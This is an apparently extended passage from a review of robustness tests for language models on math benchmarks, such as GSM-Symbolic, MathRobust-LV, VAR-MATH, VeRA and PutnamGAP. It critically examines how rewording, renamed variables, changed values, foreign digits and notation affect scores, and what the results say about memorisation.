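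This evidence isn't enough to support the claim about reasoning, because a model can lose 5 points by adding large numbers badly. Phi-2, the only model whose fall remains after every correction, seems to have lost points this way. The problems with irrelevant clauses are better evidence for the claim. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models scored significantly lower on them. The re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues didn't include that version, so it doesn't affect those results. The main reason to doubt the results is that the clauses are ambiguous, and nobody can check how ambiguous they are in the original problems because Apple hasn't published them.

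The re-analysis also provides little evidence about stronger models, because it left out the proprietary models of 2024 and everything released since. Kutakh's result for Haiku 4.5 partly fills the gap, but Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model and was no longer recent by the end of 2026. Its score of 96.6% on the variants leaves little room for names and numbers to have a large effect on school problems, even in a model of that class.

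## School problems reworded with the numbers kept: MathRobust-LV

GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in its problems as well as the names, so a lower score can just mean that the arithmetic got harder. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tried to avoid this by rewording 130 high-school problems while keeping their numbers and answers. They made four new versions of each problem, 520 in all, and tested 34 models. Most models lost a few points, but the scores of the two strongest hardly changed.

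### Dog walkers and book collectors

Half of the problems come from MATH. The other half come from past competitions on the website Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) and don't appear in MATH. Every problem had to contain an unknown, such as x, and a real-world story. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two versions of every problem, each with a new story, new sentences and a new letter for the unknown. The researchers then checked these versions by hand and made corrections.

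In the problem they print as an illustration, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and both earn money for each dog. The ratio of Denali's pay to Nate's would be the same whether Denali took on 4x more dogs or x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. The task is to find x, which isn't zero:

(16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x)

The solution is x = 5, which makes both sides equal to 3.

In the new version, Alice owns 16 rare first editions and Bob owns 12 signed copies. This time the ratio compares Alice's first editions with Bob's signed copies. It would come out the same whether Alice bought another 4y first editions or Bob gave Alice y signed copies. The official answer is still 5. But Bob's gift consists of signed copies, so on a literal reading Alice still has 16 first editions afterwards:

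(16 + 4y) / 12 = 16 / (12 − y)

This gives y = 8, with both sides equal to 4. The paper's example is not quite equivalent to the original problem, so a solver who reads it carefully may get no credit.

The flaw may also have affected the design of the test. Kirtane and colleagues first tried four kinds of change: a new letter, a new story, a full rewriting with the old letter, and a full rewriting with a new letter. They compared these on a single problem, apparently the one about the dogs, with five attempts per model. They chose the last kind partly because the best models did worst on it. GPT-4o solved the original all five times but solved that version only once. If the problem was the one about the dogs, some of the answers marked wrong may have been 8.

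### Falls of a few points

The table groups the 34 models by size and gives the change in accuracy from the originals to the variants.

| Model size | Models | Average change (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 2 billion parameters | 5 | −4.7 | −11.5 to +3.2 |
| About 4 billion | 5 | −3.2 | −6.1 to +1.9 |
| 7–8 billion | 8 | −1.5 | −6.1 to +2.8 |
| About 15 billion | 4 | −1.7 | −3.1 to +0.3 |
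| 30–33 billion | 6 | −2.4 | −5.1 to −0.7 |
| 70 billion | 1 | −1.5 | |
| Proprietary, size unknown | 5 | −2.1 | −3.5 to +0.2 |

Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models, and the average change was a drop of 2.5 points. The two largest drops were in models with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenMath-Nemotron fell from 75.4% to 63.8%, and a DeepSeek model fell from 58.4% to 48.9%. Above 7 billion parameters, size doesn't seem to matter much.

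Differences between model families are hard to establish. Kirtane and colleagues write that Qwen's "Thinking" models, which reason at length, generally fall more than the ordinary ones. That is true of the 30-billion-parameter pair (5.1 points against 1.1), but in the 4-billion-parameter pair the ordinary model fell more (5.2 against 2.8).

GPT-5 scored 97.7% on the originals and 96.9% on the variants, a difference of one problem in 130. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 96.1% to 96.3%. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written the variants, still scored 3.3 and 3.5 points lower on them.

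The paper gives no error bars or paired counts. A score of 85% on 130 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so many of the individual drops could be chance. The drops across so many models are stronger evidence, but every model faced the same variants, so flawed wordings would lower all their scores together. For a model that solves almost everything, 13 flawed variants out of 520 would be enough to cause a drop of 2.5 points. GPT-5 gave the official answer to about 504 variants, so few can have a plainly wrong official answer. More could be clumsily worded, since a strong model can often guess what the writer meant.

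Memorised wording doesn't look like the main cause. The average fall was 1.4 points on the MATH problems and 3.5 on the AoPS problems, even though MATH is a famous benchmark whose wording models may be more likely to have memorised. The AoPS problems are harder, and a new wording may throw models off more easily when they can only just solve a problem. More than half of the AoPS problems also concern counting and probability, where a small change in wording can easily change what has to be counted.

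Newer tests have found drops of a similar size. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reworded the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic and used language models to screen out rewordings that changed the meaning. Scores on the rewordings, which gave heavier changes more weight, were 1.5 to 3.8 points below accuracy on the originals. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped least (from 98.0% to 96.5%) and Phi-4-mini dropped most (from 72.3% to 68.5%). *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reworded AIME 2026 and kept the quantities and answers. Two open-weight models lost 3.3 and 10 points, but those are differences of only one and three problems on a 30-problem exam.

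### Why a weak model can seem to improve

Four of the 34 models solved fewer than half of the original problems, and all four did better on the variants. Kirtane and colleagues warn against taking this as robustness, which they think requires high accuracy on both versions as well as no drop from the originals to the variants.

The reason is that a weak model has few right answers to lose and many wrong ones that could turn right. Let A be the share of originals that a model solves, r the share of those that it fails after rewording, and g the share of the remaining problems that it now solves. Then

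change in accuracy = g(1 − A) − rA

Take r = 20% and g = 10%. A model that starts at 90% gains 1 point and loses 18, for a fall of 17. A model that starts at 30% gains 7 and loses 6, so its score rises by 1 point, even though it loses the same share of the problems it had solved. (Real models also differ in r and g, of course.)

An overall gain can also hide a loss on some of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.8 points overall and 12.1 points on the MATH half, but its score on the AoPS problems fell by more than half, from 10.7% to 4.2%.

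Even when both models' scores fall, comparing the drops in percentage points can favour the weaker model. *GSM-Plus* (2024) tested models on changed versions of GSM8K problems, some of them with different mathematics. LLaMA-2-7B fell from 13.4% to 8.1%, and GPT-4 from 93.3% to 85.6%. LLaMA-2-7B lost fewer points (5.3 against 7.7), but it lost 39% of its original score, while GPT-4 lost 8%.

*GSM-Plus* therefore reports the relative fall, along with the share of original–variant pairs in which a model solves both problems. That share was 4.0% for LLaMA-2-7B and 81.5% for GPT-4. This share is useful when a score rises, because the relative fall then becomes negative. Golsefid instead counts a model as collapsed when its accuracy drops below 80% of its starting level. None of the four models collapsed under rewording, though this threshold would also miss a fall from 98% to 80%.

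### Right on the original, wrong on the variant

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked at individual problems instead of averages, and their results are much more striking. They made 677 pairs from GSM8K, each with an original problem and a variant. The variant changes the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of the numbers in the other 336, so that "$5" becomes "5 dollars" and "60%" becomes "60 percent". They tested three small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, set to always choose the most likely next word. A flip is a pair in which the model solves the original but fails the variant.

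| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

Han and colleagues don't count flips from wrong to right. They also don't give the models' accuracy on either version, so readers can't work out how many there were.

Two studies from outside mathematics show why it matters to count flips in both directions. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items on a computer screen. Changing the visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions. Of these, 378 got worse and 320 got better, so the net change was indistinguishable from zero. Counting only the predictions that got worse would have given a flip rate of 8%. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found flips in both directions without changing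 the questions. They compressed the models to save memory, which left accuracy about the same but changed which questions the models got right.

A model that always chooses the most likely word gives the same answer to an identical prompt, but any edit, even an extra space, can change a borderline answer from right to wrong or wrong to right. Isolating the effect of number format would require knowing how many answers change after an edit that leaves the problem's meaning the same.

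Still, if accuracy is A on both versions and success on one is independent of success on the other, this kind of noise gives an expected flip rate of A(1 − A), which is never more than 25%. All three rates for number formats are well above that, so accuracy on those variants must have been lower than on the original problems, at least as the researchers scored it.

The size of the fall is hard to believe, however. The flip rates are shares of all pairs, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format group. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) measured a slightly later version of the model at 48.3% on GSM8K. Even if Mistral-7B solved the variant of every problem it had failed, edits like "5 dollars" would have lowered its accuracy by at least 26 points.

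The figures for names are odd too. In the GSM-Symbolic experiment, new names barely changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy, which stayed at roughly 75%. With a flip rate of 23.5%, accuracy could stay that steady only if the model solved the variants of nearly all the problems it had failed. The two experiments used different prompts, which may account for some of the conflict. The scoring program may also have misread some answers, such as those with a unit attached. Accuracy figures for each version would help settle the matter.

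### Following a flip through the layers

Han and colleagues also tried to find where in the model a flip begins. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 28 or 32 in these three models. The researchers used the logit lens, which shows which word the model would choose if it stopped after a given layer, based on its internal state there. They looked for the first layer at which the original and the variant led to different words. In pairs that flipped, this happened about two layers earlier than in the others. In Mistral-7B, the average was layer 9.1 for pairs that flipped and 11.6 for the rest.

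Next they reran the variant, but at one layer they replaced the internal values for the changed words with those from the original. They repeated this for every layer, using 60 flipped pairs per model. Replacing the values in at least one layer restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 pairs for Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers conclude that a small difference in wording grows as it passes through the layers. In Llama-3-8B it seems to pass through a narrow stretch where it can be corrected, while in the other two models it spreads out. This description is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the models treat "$5" and "5 dollars" differently. The growth of the difference is also a poor predictor of which pairs flip. Given one flipped pair and one stable pair, it identifies the flipped one 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.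 The analysis also focuses on the point where the model gives its answer, so it could miss an earlier mistake in the working. And if scoring errors caused some of the flips, those cases had no reasoning failure to find.

### The same sums in other digits

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested number formats using sums with no story around them. They rewrote 336 sums from ordinary digits into 20 other scripts, such as Devanagari (used for Hindi), Thai and Osmanya (a rare script for Somali). They focused on four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy fell by an average of about 66–87%, depending on the model.

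The models could read most of these numbers. When asked only to convert them into ordinary digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes in 18 of the 20 scripts, and even the weakest of the four models got 77% right overall. Results on the sums improved when the researchers wrote the whole prompt in a language that uses the script, and they improved a little more with a table matching each digit to its ordinary equivalent. The models seem to have had the necessary skills but often failed to combine them. The researchers didn't test step-by-step reasoning or calculators, and a model that first copied the sum into ordinary digits might lose much less accuracy.

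In a second experiment, the researchers kept the ordinary digits and changed only the punctuation. The number 922,436.38 becomes 922.436,38 in much of Europe and 9,22,436.38 in India. The effect was much smaller, and most models handled such numbers almost as well as plain ones. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did badly on all the punctuated formats, although it solved 96% of the MathRobust-LV variants. The models had more trouble when they had to answer in the same style, but two solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20–60%.

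Some of these sums are ambiguous, such as 922.436,38 + 4.359, where the second number means four thousand three hundred and fifty-nine. An American would read 4.359 as a little over four, and only the comma in the first number shows that this is wrong. So the test partly measures whether a model recognises the number format.

Whether these results count against a benchmark in ordinary digits depends on the claim being made. A score on English school problems doesn't have to measure ability with Osmanya digits, but the results matter to anyone who wants to use a model on texts with Devanagari numbers. The researchers fitted a mixed model, as the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic also did, to the results of three of the four language models. They estimated that the odds of a right answer in Devanagari were about a seventh of those in ordinary digits.

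### Rewording the questions that models failed

The studies so far measure how much worse a model does when a standard wording changes. Williamson and colleagues instead reworded questions that models had got wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a dragon's fire reaches 1,000 feet, and Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far while holding a gemstone. The task is to find how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. A model answered 1,200 feet, which is the length of her throw with the gemstone. When the problem was reworded in simpler sentences, the model gave the correct answer, 200 feet.

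The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each failed question, they found a question with a similar grammatical structure that the same model had solved. Llama-3-8B then rewrote the failed question in the style of the solved one. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Model | Original accuracy | Failed questions solved after rewording | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
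| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 154 | 15% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 109 | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 151 | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 103 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 57 | 28% |

If the rewordings are faithful, these successes show that the model could do the mathematics, at least with some help from the wording. The original score counted these problems as failures, so it understated what the model could do on them.

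Williamson and colleagues retested only the failed questions, so the score could go up but not down, the reverse of the limitation in the flip study. They added the gains to the original accuracy, which gave Llama-3-8B, for example, a new accuracy of 83.3%. That is too generous, because the model might have failed some of the questions it first got right if those had been reworded too.

Some of the gains may also come from having a second try. When Kutakh gave Claude Haiku 4.5 problems with new names and numbers, which were not designed to be easier to read, the model solved 5 of the 21 variants whose originals it had failed (24%). That share is about the same as in the table, though the sample is tiny and the model is different.

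Williamson and colleagues offer separate evidence that grammar matters. On GSM8K, the questions that each model failed scored higher on a measure of grammatical complexity. But most of that score comes from a count of the nouns, names, numbers and verbs in the question, so longer problems score higher, and they often need more steps as well.

The researchers checked only ten of the rewordings by hand, and all ten kept the original meaning. But all ten were successes, so they are weak evidence of how often the rewriting model changed a problem or made it easier. A fairer test would reword every question, including the ones the models had solved, and count the changes in both directions.

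## Competition problems with changed values: VAR-MATH and related tests

Competition problems are harder than school problems, and a model may remember the answers to famous ones. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) tested for memorization by applying the idea behind the GSM-Symbolic templates to two American contests. They replaced the constants in each problem with variables, drew up to five instances, and gave credit only if a model solved all of them. Scores fell steeply, especially for small models, but much of the fall comes from the scoring rule.

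### From a lottery problem to a formula

The problems come from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2023 AMC, an easier contest that students take before the AIME. In one AIME problem, Jen picks four different numbers from 1 to 10, and a lottery then draws four. She wins a prize if at least two of hers come up, and the grand prize if all four do. The problem is to find the probability that she won the grand prize, given that she won a prize. Of the possible draws, 90 match exactly two of her numbers, 24 match three and 1 matches all four. The probability is 1/115, and the required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 116.

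If the lottery numbers go up to N instead of 10, the same count gives

answer = (3N − 11)(N − 4) + 2

This is 116 for N = 10 and 202 for N = 12. Yao and colleagues worked out such formulas by hand and chose a range for each variable, here 10 to 20.

The printed template for this problem wrongly gives the set of lottery numbers as {1, 2, 3, …, 9, N}. If N = 12, the set literally contains the numbers from 1 to 9, plus 12. That is still ten numbers, so the answer is still 116, but the official answer is 202.

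The researchers could convert 37 of the 40 AMC problems, 24 of the 30 from AIME 2024, and 25 of the 30 from AIME 2025. They seem to have kept the other AIME problems unchanged. With five variants of each converted problem, the AIME 2024 set would have 120 questions and the AIME 2025 set 125. The sets actually have 126 and 130, and the extra six and five match the numbers of unconverted problems. If the sets do include the unchanged problems, the score drops on the converted problems are about a fifth to a quarter larger than the reported drops.

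New values usually change the answer, so most of these are not equivalent variants. In a few templates, however, the answer never changes. One problem asks for the probability that a frog making random jumps will land on the number 10. The probability is 1/2 for every positive whole number, so a model that remembers the answer would get all five instances right.

### What the models scored

Yao and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Earlier research had found that benchmark scores could rise even when the rewards were random or inverted, which made Yao and colleagues suspicious of the benchmarks. The table shows ten of the 13 models they tested. "Average" is the mean accuracy over the variants, and "all" is the all-variants-correct score.

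| Model | AMC 2023 original | Average | All | AIME 2024 original | Average | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base model) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3 | 49.9 | 28.9 | 15.8 | 13.4 | 4.3 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 23.9 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
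| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 87.5 | 82.7 | 73.4 |
| o4-mini-high | 100.0 | 98.2 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 |

The VAR-MATH abstract reports that the scores of models trained with reinforcement learning fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These are relative falls in the all-variants-correct score, averaged over six models with 7 billion parameters. One of the six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is the base model without reinforcement learning, and leaving it out reduces the averages to 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%. The average accuracy of the other five models fell by only 10.5%, 14.1% and 10.3%.

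The results don't show that reinforcement learning made the models more fragile either. On AMC 2023, the base model lost 38.5% of its average accuracy, more than twice as much as any of the five trained models. The larger base model, Qwen2.5-32B, lost 18.2%, while its two trained versions lost 7.2% and 14.8%.

### Five right answers out of five

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of five instances, independently, and the same chance of solving the original. Its average over the instances is 90%, but it gets all five right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Requiring all five to be correct therefore lowers its score by 31 points, or about a third, even though the new values made the problem no harder for it.

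This effect is much weaker for very good models than for middling ones. A model with a 98% chance on each instance gets all five right 90% of the time, while one with a 70% chance does so only 17% of the time. Small models would therefore show larger relative falls than strong ones even if none of them had memorised anything. For example, Light-R1-7B-DS's average accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 40.8% to 40.6%, but its all-variants-correct score was 23.8%, which Yao and colleagues report as a fall of 41.7%.

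The strict rule has its uses, since a lucky guess on one instance earns nothing. But a fair comparison would apply the same rule to the originals, by running each original problem five times and counting the problems that the model solves every time. If p is the chance of solving a particular original on one run, then

expected share solved five times out of five = average of p⁵ over all problems

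Yao and colleagues could have estimated this from their own data, because the smaller models answered every question 16 times. If a model solved an original in 12 of its 16 runs, 792 of the 4,368 ways to choose five runs contain only right answers, so that problem would count as 0.18 of a success. (For the four strongest models the number of runs is unclear. The paper describes a single run per problem, but o4-mini-high's 91.8% on AIME 2024 would then mean 27.5 problems out of 30.)

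Repeated runs also help to distinguish slips from memorised answers on individual problems. If a model solves the original in 14 of 16 runs and each variant about equally often, its failures are slips. If it solves the original in all 16 runs but each variant in only 4, the new values lower its accuracy. It may have memorised the original answer, or the new values may make the problem harder. Making the same kind of changes to problems the model is unlikely to have seen can help separate these explanations. If its accuracy doesn't fall on those problems, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation.

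Scores on sets this small are also noisy. *TGRL* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 4.1 points across five repetitions of a 16-answer evaluation on the same three exams. A fall of 2 or 3 points in one model's average could easily be chance.

### Signs of memorised answers

Some of the small models probably did remember answers. Oat-Zero-7B's average fell from 34.0% to 22.3% on AIME 2024, but only from 9.2% to 8.4% on AIME 2025, which took place after its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came out. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives more direct evidence about the base model. Given only part of each problem, the model scored 58.0% on MATH-500 and 0.0% on AIME 2025, so it had probably seen the MATH-500 problems before.

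Even so, contamination may not explain the strange results with random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that such effects don't require it, and presents tasks without signs of contamination on which Qwen and Llama models were already strong. A model may be good at a kind of task before the extra training starts.

### New numbers in MATH problems

A similar test appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, wrote short programs that generate new versions of existing problems. They used 115 problems from MATH and 115 from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and drew five versions of each. These are some of the results for the MATH half:

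| Model | Originals | Average over variants | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4% | 46.4% | 25.2% |

Hong and colleagues also counted the problems for which a model solved the original but at most one of the five variants. Random slips hardly affect this count, because a model with a 90% chance of solving each variant would fail four or more of the five only about once in 2,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1 failed that many on 7 of the 115. Those seven problems account for at least 28 of its 43 wrong answers on the variants, so most of its drop in accuracy comes from a few problems that it failed repeatedly.

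Models that memorised the original problems could produce this pattern, but so could a few faulty templates. One MATH problem asks for the cosine of an angle in a right triangle with legs of 10 and 24. The hypotenuse is 26 and the answer is 5/13. In one variant the legs are 16 and 10, so the hypotenuse is √356, and the official answer is the rounded decimal 0.85. The program checks answers by exact text matching, so unless the prompt asked for two decimals, a model could be marked wrong for leaving its answer as a fraction with a square root. Most of the other strong models also had between five and ten such problems, including GPT-4o with seven, though their overall accuracy varied widely. This would be expected if the same few templates caused trouble for every model, but the paper doesn't list the problems.

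The researchers say they controlled the difficulty of the new versions by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors. They also report that models with lower accuracy on the MATH variants lost more accuracy (a correlation of −0.72). Part of this correlation is built in, because a model that does badly on the variants by chance has both lower accuracy and a larger loss.

### When the old method stops working

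The variants so far are supposed to need the same method as the originals. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also includes variants that need a different one. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two variants of each, with as few edits as possible. The original method still works on the simple variant but not on the hard one.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting together. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 sit in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. There are now 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either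 order, so 20 choices succeed and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. When the researchers repeated the problem 20 times, the model answered correctly in half of the runs, and they attributed three of its ten errors to this mistake.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4%. All 18 models did much worse on the hard variants, but a solver who had never seen the originals should also do worse, because the hard variants need more advanced methods. The drop measures how well a model copes with a new, harder problem that looks like an old one. It isn't a format gap, and it doesn't show how much the original score overstated the model's ability on the original kind of problem.

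The individual mistakes are more informative than the size of the fall. Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods. One hard variant asks for the smallest whole number that satisfies an equation, where the original asked for all of them. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini did the mathematics correctly but gave every solution it had found instead of the smallest. Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt helped models with some hard variants and misled them on others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall.

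The simple variants can help test for memorization because 164 of the 279 problems come from the part of MATH that developers may use for training, and 115 from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath-13B, an older model, scored 32.3% on the original training problems but only 7.3% on their simple variants. On the test problems, its score rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Greater difficulty does not easily explain the drop, since the same kind of editing did not lower its score on the test problems. None of the leading models showed a drop close to this size on the training problems. The score for o1-mini went from 93.9% to 93.3% on the training problems and from 94.8% to 97.4% on the test problems.

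### Renamed variables and rebuilt problems in the Putnam competition

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) uses a much larger collection, PutnamGAP, which contains 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, from 1938 to 2024. About three quarters of them ask for a proof. A language model marked the solutions using a reference solution and a set of criteria. On a sample of 50, graders from three companies agreed on at least 49.

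Each problem comes with four renamed versions and one rebuilt version. In a 1938 problem, for example, the task is to find the shape of a buoy that has the largest volume for a given surface area. The buoy is a cylinder with a cone at each end, and each cone is as tall as the cylinder. The renamed versions are equivalent variants that replace only the letters for radius, height, volume and so on with helpful names, unrelated words, misleading terms or random letters. In the misleading version, the volume is called "surfacearea". In the rebuilt version, the buoy has only one cone, half as tall as the cylinder, so the solution follows the same plan but gives a different answer.

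| Model | Original | Helpful names | Unrelated words | Misleading names | Random letters | Rebuilt problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8 | 42.6 | 39.0 | 40.9 | 37.6 | 27.6 |
| o4-mini | 41.5 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 29.1 |

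Renaming lowered no model's score by more than 6 points across the 18 models, and helpful names made little difference. This format gap is real but small, considering how awkward some of the names are.

Individual results were much less stable. Over all models, about a third of the problems solved in the original form were failed after renaming, so the models must have solved many others that they had failed before. Part of this is chance. Hao and colleagues had four models of varying strength retry, without extra help, renamed problems that they had failed after solving the original. The models solved roughly a quarter of them.

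Rebuilding the problems lowered scores by about 10 points on average, and by 12 to 15 for the five models in the table. The researchers conclude that current models' main weakness is adapting a proof plan to a changed setting. But the rebuilt problems are often harder. In the original buoy problem, the best ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5, while the rebuilt version leads to the cubic equation 15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0, whose solution is roughly 1.552.

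To check this, another language model compared the difficulty of all 1,051 pairs without seeing the test results. It rated 487 of the rebuilt problems as harder than the originals, 27 as easier, and 537 as equally hard. For the equally hard problems, the average fall shrank to 3.4 points, compared with up to 2.0 for renaming. The models had also scored lower on the originals of these problems (21.5%, against about 28% for the whole collection), which left less room for a fall. But the fall was also smaller as a share of the original score, at about a sixth, compared with about a third for the whole collection. Greater difficulty therefore seems to explain a large part of the fall, though the changed setting seems to have some effect too.

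Hao and colleagues also gave models the opening lines of an expert solution. This raised the success rate on failed renamed problems from about a quarter to between 35% and 44%. On rebuilt problems the rate rose from 16% to 23%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.078). The researchers see two distinct kinds of failure, which is possible, but there were far fewer cases for the rebuilt problems. For those, the opening lines turned 15 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures, a ratio not very different from the 90 and 28 for renamed problems.

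They later ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on a sample of 100 problems. On the 76 rebuilt problems with usable results, its accuracy fell from 56.6% in the original form to 32.9% in the rebuilt form. It solved 24 only in the original form and 6 only in the rebuilt form. Renaming with random letters lowered its accuracy by 11.8 points, more than any renaming did for the 18 earlier models. The other three kinds of renaming had no significant effect. A newer model is therefore not necessarily more consistent, although the sample is small and doesn't adjust for difficulty.

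### AIME variants for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of changed values on recent models, and it includes the kind of control that VAR-MATH lacks. GPT-5 wrote a template, a value generator and an answer program for each problem. Experts then solved 220 of the resulting competition problems by hand and accepted all of them. Sixteen models, mostly from the second half of 2025, answered each original and each variant five times. The score is average accuracy, so one wrong answer doesn't make a model fail the whole problem.

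| Source | Originals | Variants | Change (points) | Models with lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 16 of 16 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 81.3% on AIME 2024. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 75.3% on AIME 2024 but only from 88.7% to 88.3% on AIME 2025. Accuracy hardly changed when the same process was applied to Beyond-AIME, a set of 100 problems that are at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems but much less widely used. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the falls on AIME reflect familiarity with the problems, which would also explain why accuracy fell more on the older exam.

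The control makes this much stronger evidence of familiarity than VAR-MATH, but each exam has only 30 problems. A fall of 14 points equals about four problems, and the difference between the two years equals about two. The paper's confidence intervals account for variation between models but not for the choice of problems. When Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants instead of GPT-5, scores on AIME 2024 again fell about twice as much as on the other year's exam, but these variants came from the same 30 originals.

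Some variants may also be harder. One geometry problem gives a triangle's circumradius and inradius as 13 and 6, and the answer is 468. A printed variant changes the radii to 89 and 22 and translates the problem into Spanish. Its answer is 11,748, which is too large to be an AIME answer. In another case, a model failed because it stopped a case analysis at four, as in the original solution, although the new values required it to go further. The model reused a familiar solution, but the new problem also needed a slightly different argument.

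VAR-MATH covers the same two exams, but its results for strong models look quite different. All four of its strongest models lost more average accuracy on AIME 2025 (6 to 7 points) than on AIME 2024 (3 to 5 points), the reverse of what Cheng and colleagues found. The two tests include what seem to be closely related versions of one ByteDance model, with similar scores on the original problems. On AIME 2024, one version lost 4.8 points in VAR-MATH and the other lost 13.3 in VeRA. Both tests changed the values, so a memorised final answer would usually have been useless in either. The way the variants were written must therefore account for much of the difference, and the size of the memory effect in strong models remains uncertain.

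None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026. To settle whether familiarity is the cause in newer models, Cheng and colleagues suggest making variants of an old exam and of one published after all the models finished training. If it is, scores should fall only on the variants of the old exam.

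## The same mathematics in different notation: GeoRepEval and TREAT

New values usually change a problem's answer and sometimes its difficulty. Rewriting the problem in another notation keeps the values and the answer, so it should isolate the effect of format better. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, listed for the ICML 2026 conference, tried this on school geometry with a test, GeoRepEval. All eleven models solved fewer problems in vector notation than in ordinary geometric language. But the scores are surprisingly low in every notation, and judging by the paper's own numbers, the answer format or the marking seems to have lowered them.

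### One triangle in three forms

GeoRepEval has 158 problems from Indian high-school textbooks, each in three forms. The Euclidean form describes a figure by its lengths and angles, the coordinate form gives the positions of its points as numbers, and the vector form uses arrows with a length and a direction. Gemini Pro wrote the parallel versions, and the researchers checked them by hand.

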